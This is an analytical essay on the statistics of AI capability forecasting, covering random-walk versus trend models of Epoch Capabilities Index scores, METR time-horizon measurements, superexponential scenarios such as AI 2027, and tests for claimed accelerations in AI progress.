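The observed steps are about 19 times as probable under the straight line as under a pure random walk. That is fairly strong evidence against the random walk, but not against permanent shocks in general. The steps are almost as probable under the model in the second row as under the line, yet that model's interval for the growth rate is about twice as wide. Under the model in the third row, they are still about a third as probable as under the line, and the forecast interval is three times as wide. The intervals in the middle rows are also calculated as if the ratio of permanent shocks to noise were known, so they are somewhat too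 narrow if that model is right.

The ratio is hard to estimate from a short series. The estimate of the permanent part can be zero even when permanent shocks exist. *State-space discrete logistic model* fits a model of the same type to 100 evenly spaced observations of a simulated population, with equal process and measurement variance, and still warns that even simple models of this kind can cause frustrating complications. For a series of 13 AI models, it is safer to report forecasts for several plausible ratios than to rely on one estimate.

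### A score far above the line

A later score provides a check on these models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. For that date, the straight line in the table above gives a 95% interval of 164.8 to 171.0, which ends 3 points below the new score. The random walk's interval, 161.4 to 176.0, includes it. The interval for the mixture with small permanent shocks ends almost 2 points too low, while the one for the mixture with larger shocks just includes the score, with an upper limit of 174.1. Epoch AI's own 90% interval, which also allows for errors in the scores, ended at about 173.9.

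Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about 50 times as probable under the random walk as under the straight line. That outweighs the earlier evidence for the line, which was about 19 to 1. But one model's score is a poor basis for reversing the conclusion. Lowering it by one point would cut the ratio to about 20, and Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates all the scores. The model also attracted attention because its score was unusually high.

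The result is still a reason not to rely on the line's narrow interval. If later models fall back towards the old line, the jump was temporary. If they stay a few points above it and continue at about 14 points a year, the jump was a permanent shock. Faster growth from the new level would indicate a trend break. Bogaart and colleagues likewise describe the score as "just one data point" in the debate over whether AI is speeding up its own development.

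### Errors that many scores share

All the tests above use residuals, the differences between scores and a fitted line, so they cannot detect an error that grows steadily over time. Suppose the index is accurate for o1-mini but overstates later models by a steadily growing amount, reaching 2 points for Claude Fable 5. This error would leave every residual unchanged but add 1.15 points a year to the slope, almost as much as the naive margin of error of 1.4.

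Such errors are possible because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets its scale by fixing a 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the estimated gap between those two models is 5% too small before scaling, every other gap will be about 5% too large after it, and so will the slope.

The reported uncertainties are consistent with shared errors. The 90% intervals for the record-setting reasoning models imply a typical standard error of about 1.4 points. If these errors were independent, the scores would scatter around the line by at least that much, even if true progress followed the line exactly. The actual scatter is 1.2 points. Shared errors would reduce the scatter, but so would selecting only records, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

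In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its previous ECI method with a Bayesian one, which starts with assumptions about plausible values and updates them with benchmark results. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) writes that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI can now estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

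A Bayesian model makes such comparisons possible because it produces many plausible versions of the whole set of scores. In each version, an error that two models share raises or lowers both, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. In symbols,

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose two models score 2 points apart and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the higher-scoring model has an 83% chance of being the better one. If the standard errors are still 1.5 points but both errors include a shared component with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the chance is 94%. The interval around each score is the same in both cases, so readers cannot work out the probability from the intervals alone.

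The same approach can account for shared errors when fitting a trend line. An analyst would fit a line to each plausible set of scores and use the spread of the slopes to measure uncertainty. An error shared by all the models from one period would then tilt the line in some of those fits. Epoch AI's earlier bootstrap did much the same. Neither method alone accounts for persistent shocks to progress. Even with perfect scores, 13 models would provide little evidence for distinguishing shocks that fade from shocks that last, so the analyst would still need to model the errors around the trend separately.

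The Bayesian scores also depend on how the analyst handles perfect benchmark scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. An S-shaped curve only approaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability, and the analyst has to cap scores slightly below 100%. Ho and colleagues noted a related difficulty in their original model: mistakes in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%. The strongest models get the most near-perfect scores, so a poorly chosen cap could affect recent models more than older ones, which would change the slope without necessarily leaving a pattern in the residuals. Recalculating the index with several reasonable caps, and refitting the trend each time, would show how much the choice matters.

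## How published studies of task-length horizons treat uncertainty

METR estimates the uncertainty in its time-horizon trend more carefully than is done for most AI trend lines. It resamples its test results to see how much the doubling time varies, which accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for persistent shocks to progress. Other analysts have since varied many steps of the measurement, and the estimated growth rate has changed fairly little. The shape of the curve is much less certain, and it matters more for long forecasts.

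### From test runs to a doubling time

The trend first appeared in March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models on 170 tasks, with about eight attempts per task. (A later version of the paper gives the doubling time of 207 days.) The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take around 30 hours. For each model, they fitted the curve

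P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Some tasks are variations on a theme, such as making crosswords of different sizes. To stop large families of similar tasks from dominating, they gave each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size.

They then regressed log h on release date using ordinary least squares. The slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The R-squared of 0.83 they also report is from a different regression, of models' average success on a task against the log of the time the task takes humans.

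Kwa and colleagues used a three-level bootstrap to calculate the interval for the doubling time. They drew task families at random with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the resulting doubling times.

Having the bootstrap draw whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if they were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, eight attempts carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7ρ) independent ones, or about 1.8 when ρ is 0.5. The curve fit ignores this correlation, but the bootstrap largely corrects the error bars for it.

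In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The added long tasks lowered the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. On the new tasks, recent models' horizons were doubling about every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the release, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

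Progress soon outpaced the new tasks too. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

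### What the interval leaves out

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, well outside the original interval of 171 to 249. The two results don't contradict each other, because that interval assumes one constant growth rate from 2019 to early 2025 and doesn't allow for a later change. Growing from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes 3.8 doublings. At the rates inside the original interval, this would take 21 to 31 months. At the newer rate it would take 14. (Whether growth sped up in 2024 is a separate question with its own statistical tests.)

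The bootstrap also uses the same models and release dates every time, so it estimates how much the slope would differ if METR had picked different tasks, but not how much it would differ if chance had made progress faster or slower. Suppose, using an invented figure, that permanent shocks to progress have a standard deviation of half a doubling over a year. Over six years, they give the average growth rate a standard error of 0.5/√6, or 0.20 doublings a year. This is slightly more than the standard error of about 0.17 that the published interval implies for the choice of tasks. Combining the two widens the 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.1 doublings a year to roughly 1.2 to 2.2.

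Errors that models share, such as those from an unusually easy batch of tasks, are harder to assess. A bootstrap reproduces them only if it draws one set of tasks, refits all the models on that set, and then refits the trend line. But in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR describes resampling the tasks independently for each model.

Independent draws don't affect the interval around a single model's horizon, but they could make the interval for the slope too wide or too narrow, as the next table shows. The table assumes 13 models released six months apart, with a typical error of half a doubling in each horizon, which is about what METR's usual interval of a factor of two either way implies.

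| How the errors relate across models | True standard error of the slope (doublings per year) | Standard error from independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The same for every model | 0 | 0.07 |
| Change steadily from the oldest model to the newest | 0.27 | 0.10 |

If the 2025 paper drew resamples independently for each model, its trend interval would be too wide for an error that affects all models equally and too narrow for one that grows with capability. Using the same draw for every model would fix both problems when the errors come from which tasks METR happened to include. It would not fix mistakes in the recorded task lengths, because a task with the wrong length keeps that length in every resample.

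Kwa and colleagues checked that the trend was not sensitive to task weights, to a technical setting in the curve fitting, or to using weighted instead of ordinary least squares. These checks don't test whether the residuals of successive models are correlated or whether shocks fade. METR's March 2026 note contains no such test because it examines the horizons, not the trend line fitted to them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes an appendix of diagnostics for time horizons. A direct test for autocorrelation would have little power on 13 models, as the ECI series shows, so passing one would be weak evidence that the errors are independent.

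### How much the measurement matters

METR's March 2026 note followed the discovery that the fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note then tests other reasonable analysis choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. That model had the longest horizon at the time, so too few tasks were hard enough to estimate its curve precisely.

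AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so a few failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now had more successes. Alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

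Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. For most other models, the change was within 5% to 10%.

METR is least sure about how long tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. To measure how this noise affects horizons, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference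 to 50% horizons.

Most of these changes lower the newest horizons and so flatten the trend, with a larger effect on short series than on long ones. If an analyst lowers the three newest horizons by 36%, a doubling time of 212 days becomes about 226 in a series of 13 models spread evenly over six years. In a series of ten models spread evenly over two years, the same change turns a doubling time of 3.6 months into about 4.0. Growth is still rapid in both cases.

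ErnestScribbler's check of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but changed the horizons much more. The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the trend's slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those people probably finished faster than typical professionals would have. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

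Kwa and colleagues report a bias that depends on task length. They repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from annotators who assumed an engineer familiar with the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute the gap to the annotators underestimating the time for the easiest tasks by more than for the hard ones, which made weak models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

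Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they allowed only to rise and applied to all 26 AI models. They also built an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Their model gives every task its own difficulty and allows tasks in the same family to share errors.

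To compare the methods, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both new methods were more accurate than METR's on all 12 measures. The horizon estimates changed most for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, which assumed that the straight-line relationship was correct. For the strongest AI models, all three methods gave nearly the same success curves.

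Nguyen and Fithian's results leave the exponential trend in METR's horizons intact. When they rescaled their ability scores to METR's units, the scores matched METR's log horizons with an R-squared of 0.996. They suggest that METR's figures may work better as a measure of general ability than as literal task lengths. Their statistical models don't use release dates, so the results don't show whether errors persist from one AI model to the next.

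METR's researchers make limited claims about any single model's horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote for METR in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He considered the important result to be the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months. He argued that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that vary with task length would not change the slope much.

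The arithmetic supports Kwa's argument for the long trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so a bias that grows to a factor of two over the whole range changes the slope by about 8%. The argument is weaker for recent data. Growth from a 1-hour to a 12-hour horizon is only 3.6 doublings, so the same factor of two would change that slope by 28%. Kwa also relays a colleague's warning that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

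Similar trends on other benchmarks offer some further support, but a critic of this argument objects in Transformer that those benchmarks share the weaknesses of METR's. The critic says that many of their task lengths are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them.

### Curves that fit the past equally well

If the doubling time shrinks, growth is superexponential, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. If it lengthens, the line flattens.

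Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested four trend shapes on the Time Horizon 1.1 data. He used a Bayesian item-response model that estimated task difficulty, AI ability and the trend in ability together. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A quadratic curve, a power law and a curve with a ceiling fit about as well. The table shows when the straight line, the quadratic and the power law reach two thresholds at 50% success. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either.

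| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |

For the 125-year threshold, the straight line's interval is 28 months wide. The three intervals together cover more than five years, and the curve with a ceiling adds a substantial possibility of never reaching the threshold. An analyst who reports the interval for only one shape therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty. Moss adds that even his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human task times as exact.

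He compared the shapes by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. This is a lenient test for choosing a forecast, because each fit still uses results from before and after the missing one. All four shapes were smooth, and he did not include a random walk with drift, even though a run of positive, permanent shocks near the end of a series would bend a fitted curve upwards just as real acceleration would.

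The results also depend on the period studied. On recent data, Moss's power law favoured superexponential growth and made a slowdown look unlikely. A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would fit the years since 2019 poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly bent power law would fit the whole range best. When Moss added the older models, the fits were still close, but the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data barely changed his starting assumption about that date.

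Others have read a plateau into the same kind of data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and finds that the fastest growth is already in the past. This shows that an S-curve can match the existing points, which is a fair warning to anyone who treats a good exponential fit as proof of endless exponential growth. But it is weak evidence that a plateau is coming. An S-curve with a ceiling K can be written as

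y = x / (1 + x/K)

where x is the exponential curve that it follows at first. The ratio of y to x is then 1 − y/K. If the ceiling is 100 hours and the horizon has reached 12, the S-curve is only 12% below the exponential, far less than the error in a single horizon. If x doubles every four months, a year later the exponential predicts 109 hours and the S-curve 52. After two years the figures are 873 and 90. By the time the curves are easy to tell apart, the forecast has already succeeded or failed.

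A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* points out that many success curves besides METR's give the same exponential trend. This is good evidence that the past growth is not an artefact of one formula. It does not settle whether growth will plateau, because the choice of curve concerns how analysts calculate each model's point, not how later points will continue.

### Turning horizons into dates

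The best-known use of the trend is in *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. One of its forecasting models calculates how many times the current time horizon must double to reach that of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. It then calculates how long those doublings would take, adjusting for AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters ran many simulations, drawing the doubling time and the required horizon from probability distributions and assigning weights to different growth shapes. They chose these distributions by judgement, so the distributions could be much wider than a regression's error bars, but their width also depended on what the forecasters considered plausible.

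In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d of the previous one, then N doublings take

T·(1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

The next table applies this to an invented example. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon in the 2025 paper, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The target is 125 years of full-time work, about 20 doublings away.

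| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to reach 125 years | Extra time if the starting horizon were 1,000 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 21 years | 40 years |
| Equally long | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% shorter | 3.3 years | 4 months |

With d at 0.9, the curve reaches an infinite horizon in 45 months, because infinitely many doublings take no longer than that. The blogger titotal objected to this property in a detailed critique in June 2025. A forecast that hardly depends on the starting horizon depends little on METR's measurements and mostly on the assumed 10%. The required horizon matters little for the same reason. Raising it from 125 years to 1,250 adds 15 months if the doubling time is constant, but less than two months if it shrinks by 10% each time.

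Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, conceded several errors in reply and revised the model, but he continued to treat superexponential growth as a serious possibility. The main argument for it is that an AI that can reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years has presumably learned to plan, notice its mistakes and acquire whatever skills it lacks. It would be odd if it then needed four more doublings, each taking as long as the earlier ones, before it could handle tasks of 160 years. Kwa agrees that there is a good argument for growth eventually becoming superexponential, since a fully general AI would arguably have no limit on task length.

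The argument doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and existing data are little help. In the example above, the first four doublings take 15.5 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would have doubled 3.4 times by then. The gap is about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.5, which is smaller than METR's usual uncertainty for one model, a factor of two either way. A commenter under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) notes that the scenario's superexponential curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, so people can check a steep enough curve early, but not one that bends more gently or later.

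The later AI Futures model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, has an explicit setting for this assumption, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the previous one. This is an improvement because readers can change the setting and see what happens. According to Kwa, changing it alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, a much larger range than any of the published intervals for the trend's slope would suggest.

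How the horizon is defined adds more uncertainty. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length but only 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task. METR's researchers replied that their method already comes closer to describing a random task, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed it. A statistician who works with METR used a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short partly because Moss's model treated guessed task lengths the same way as measured ones.

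In Moss's straight-line model, the 125-year horizon at 80% success arrives in December 2032 for average tasks and in August 2034 for random ones. With the quadratic curve, the date for random tasks is December 2030. Moss concludes that such dates depend largely on prior beliefs about the trend's shape. The horizons measured so far fit all the shapes, so a forecaster can combine the shapes into a single distribution but has to weight them using arguments about how AI develops.

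## How published claims of faster AI progress were tested

Claims of a trend break have a large effect on forecasts, because a forecaster who believes progress sped up last year will extend the newer, steeper line. Epoch AI and METR published several such claims between late 2025 and November 2026. The usual evidence is that two lines with different slopes fit the scores better than one. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and chance alone can make the improvement look impressive, especially if errors persist or if the analyst picks the dividing date after seeing the data.

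### How chance produces a change of slope

The 13 record-setting reasoning models on the ECI lie close to a single line that rises by about 14 points a year. Even so, comparing average growth before and after one of these models can suggest a speed-up, depending on which model the analyst picks.

| Dividing model | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
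| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 13.9 | 16.9 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 Pro scored about 2 points below the line. A low score at the dividing point makes progress look slower before it and faster after it, so an analyst who searches for the biggest speed-up will tend to pick a dividing point where a model scored low by chance.

Permanent shocks create larger differences. In a random walk with constant drift, the average growth rates of two successive periods lasting T₁ and T₂ years differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

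s·√(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the shocks over a year. For two periods of two years each, this equals s. The random walk fitted to the 13 ECI records had yearly shocks of 4.6 points, so its growth would typically differ by 4.6 points a year between the two periods even though nothing about the process had changed.

Searching for the date of a slope change makes false alarms more common. If the date is fixed in advance and errors are independent, a change in slope is significant at the 5% level when it is at least about 2 standard errors from zero. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest result will pass that threshold by chance much more than 5% of the time. In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out thresholds that account for the search. For a change in an average, such as the average step of a random walk, the threshold is about 3 standard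 errors if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data.

The threshold is lower for two lines that meet at the break, because moving the break a little barely changes the fit. A standard approximation puts it at about 2.6 standard errors when the search leaves out the first and last 10% of dates. An analyst who used 2 instead would find a break in about a fifth of series that have none. Trying 5,000 dates instead of 50 hardly changes the threshold, since neighbouring dates give nearly the same result. These thresholds assume the standard error is right, so they don't correct for one that ignores autocorrelation.

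### Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It started with 149 models and kept the 17 that set records, then fitted

ECI = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − c)

where c is the break date, b is the slope before it and b + d is the slope after it. It tried 5,000 values of c between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, and R-squared was 0.965.

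A single line through the same records has an R-squared of 0.94, so the high figure does little to support a break. Epoch AI therefore compared the two fits with information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of parameters. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. AIC fell from 48.8 for the single line to 43.6 for the two-part line, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converted the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, both in favour of the break.

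AIC and BIC both treat the residuals as independent. They also count the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date found by searching. With the actual release dates, the same approximation suggests that AIC would still select two lines in up to a third of series with no break and independent errors, and BIC in up to a sixth. An AIC improvement as large as Epoch AI's would occur in about 4% of such series, or 0.7% if Epoch AI had fixed the break date in advance.

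The break narrowly passes a 5% test that allows for the search, but only if errors are independent. The residuals around the two-part line have a correlation of 0.23 from one record to the next. That isn't significant with 17 points, but if it were the true correlation, an equally large improvement in fit would arise by chance in roughly one series in eight. The two slopes differ by 7.1 points a year, which is only 1.5 standard deviations for a random walk with yearly shocks of 4.6 points. The difference is 5 standard deviations if permanent shocks are as small as 1.4 points, a size that fitted the later ECI records much better.

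Three of the oldest models (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) account for three-quarters of the squared residuals around the two-part line. Between Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022, the record rose by 14.6 points in 97 days, faster than in any comparable period since. That jump may partly reflect where the data begin, because the first model in any dataset is automatically a record. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, many of which have very wide intervals.

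If the series starts with GPT-3.5 instead and the break stays in April 2024, the slope is 4.5 points a year before the break and 16.0 after it. The ratio rises to 3.6, above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The evidence for a break becomes much stronger, because the two-part line cuts the sum of squared residuals from 216 to 33. Even if neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, an improvement that large would occur without a break only about 1% of the time. Some speed-up around 2024 is well supported, but its estimated size depends heavily on whether the series includes three weak models from 2021 and early 2022.

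### What the resampling showed

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records with replacement 2,000 times. The two-part line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. Every resample comes from data that already contain the bend, so most will contain it too, whether a lasting change or a run of lucky models caused it. The percentages therefore don't measure the probability that the break is real. Each resample also includes only about 11 different records on average, and AIC counts the repeats as new evidence.

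A separate bootstrap resampled all the models and found a new set of records each time. It produced the interval for the ratio and a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. This method accounts for chance in which models the dataset includes, but drawing models one at a time breaks up any runs of related errors.

A better test would be to simulate thousands of series under the null hypothesis of one constant slope, with realistic errors, then keep only the record-setters and run the whole search on each series. The share of series in which AIC improved by 5.2 or more would be the actual false-positive rate for Epoch AI's result. Repeating this with independent errors, persistent errors and a random walk would show how much persistence is needed to explain the bend.

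A block bootstrap could generate the errors from the data by adding runs of consecutive residuals to the single line. But if the break is real, the single line's residuals also include its effect, so they look more persistent than the true errors. Their autocorrelation is 0.47, twice that of the residuals around the two-part line.

The interval for the break date ends in August 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Epoch AI describes the break as roughly coinciding with their rise. Forcing the lines to meet may partly explain the early date. If capability jumped in September 2024, a continuous line could reach the higher level only by rising faster before then. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of about 40% in METR's time horizons, with a break in October 2024. It didn't compare the two-part line with smooth exponential growth, so the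 analysis can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested a similar detector on artificial data. They simulated AI models whose capability suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, along with benchmarks that became harder at a steady rate. They estimated each model's capability from the simulated benchmark scores, fitted a two-part line to the frontier and declared an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

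With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of speed within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half the baseline level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the detector found a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

They then simulated series with no acceleration. The detector still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This also casts some doubt on the fast detection times, because a detector that often raises false alarms will sometimes raise one just after a real acceleration begins.

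Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the detector would catch 90% of real cases. If the detector's false-positive rate is 38%, an alarm would raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to 37%. It would rise to 62% if the false-positive rate were 14%, and to 29% if it were 54%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

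The false alarms occur partly because the detector uses the ratio of the slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A line through two or three recent models can easily be twice as steep by chance. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and suggest replacing it with methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing. Sequential tests are designed for checking for a change every time a new result arrives. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so these tests use stricter thresholds to control the risk over the whole monitoring period.

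On real scores, the detector found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have raised an alarm. This analysis and Epoch AI's December analysis apply nearly the same method to nearly the same scores, so one does not independently support the other.

### Testing curves on later scores

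Epoch AI used a stronger design in April 2026. It compared how well eight curves predicted scores they had not been fitted to, on four measures of capability. One was a straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one used BIC to choose between a single line and a line with a break. The other five bent upwards, ranging from slightly faster than linear to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

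For each curve, Epoch AI fitted the early data, predicted all the later scores, added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

| Measure | First forecasts use data up to | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Speed-up |
| METR's 50% time horizon (log scale) | January 2024 | Speed-up |
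| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Speed-up |
| Index based on WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | One straight line |

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

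This design is more robust because a curve doesn't score better for following random variation in the data used to fit it. A bend caused by two models that did well by chance will usually make the next forecasts worse, and extra parameters help only if they improve those forecasts. Epoch AI also deleted single observations, or continuous 10% blocks in the daily data, to check whether one unusual period decided the ranking. It counted a curve as one of the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these deletions.

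Persistent errors can still affect the ranking because successive tests overlap. Adding one model to the fit leaves most of the data and most of the predicted scores unchanged. The ECI forecasts cover fewer than four separate six-month periods between June 2024 and April 2026, so chance results in one period could favour the same curve in many tests. Epoch AI describes its deletion method as approximate and not a formal statistical test. The method also gives no false-positive rate; estimating one would require simulated series without a speed-up.

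Epoch AI did not include a random walk with drift among the eight curves. A random walk adjusts immediately to a permanent jump, so if it predicted as well as the separate lines, the case for a lasting change in slope would be weaker. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models also relied on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because nobody had released any.

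The three measures that sped up are not fully independent. The mathematics index uses benchmarks that also feed into the ECI, and all three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

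The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a general speed-up. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break in the trend.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate of 6 points a year. Growth among non-reasoning models was also uneven. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the following year.

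The slope of 6 averages a nearly flat year and a fast one, and the flat year depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval 9 points wide. Progress may have sped up before reasoning models appeared, or for reasons that also helped other models. In its April study, Epoch AI noted that several changes happened within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used to answer each question.

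### The dispute over Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

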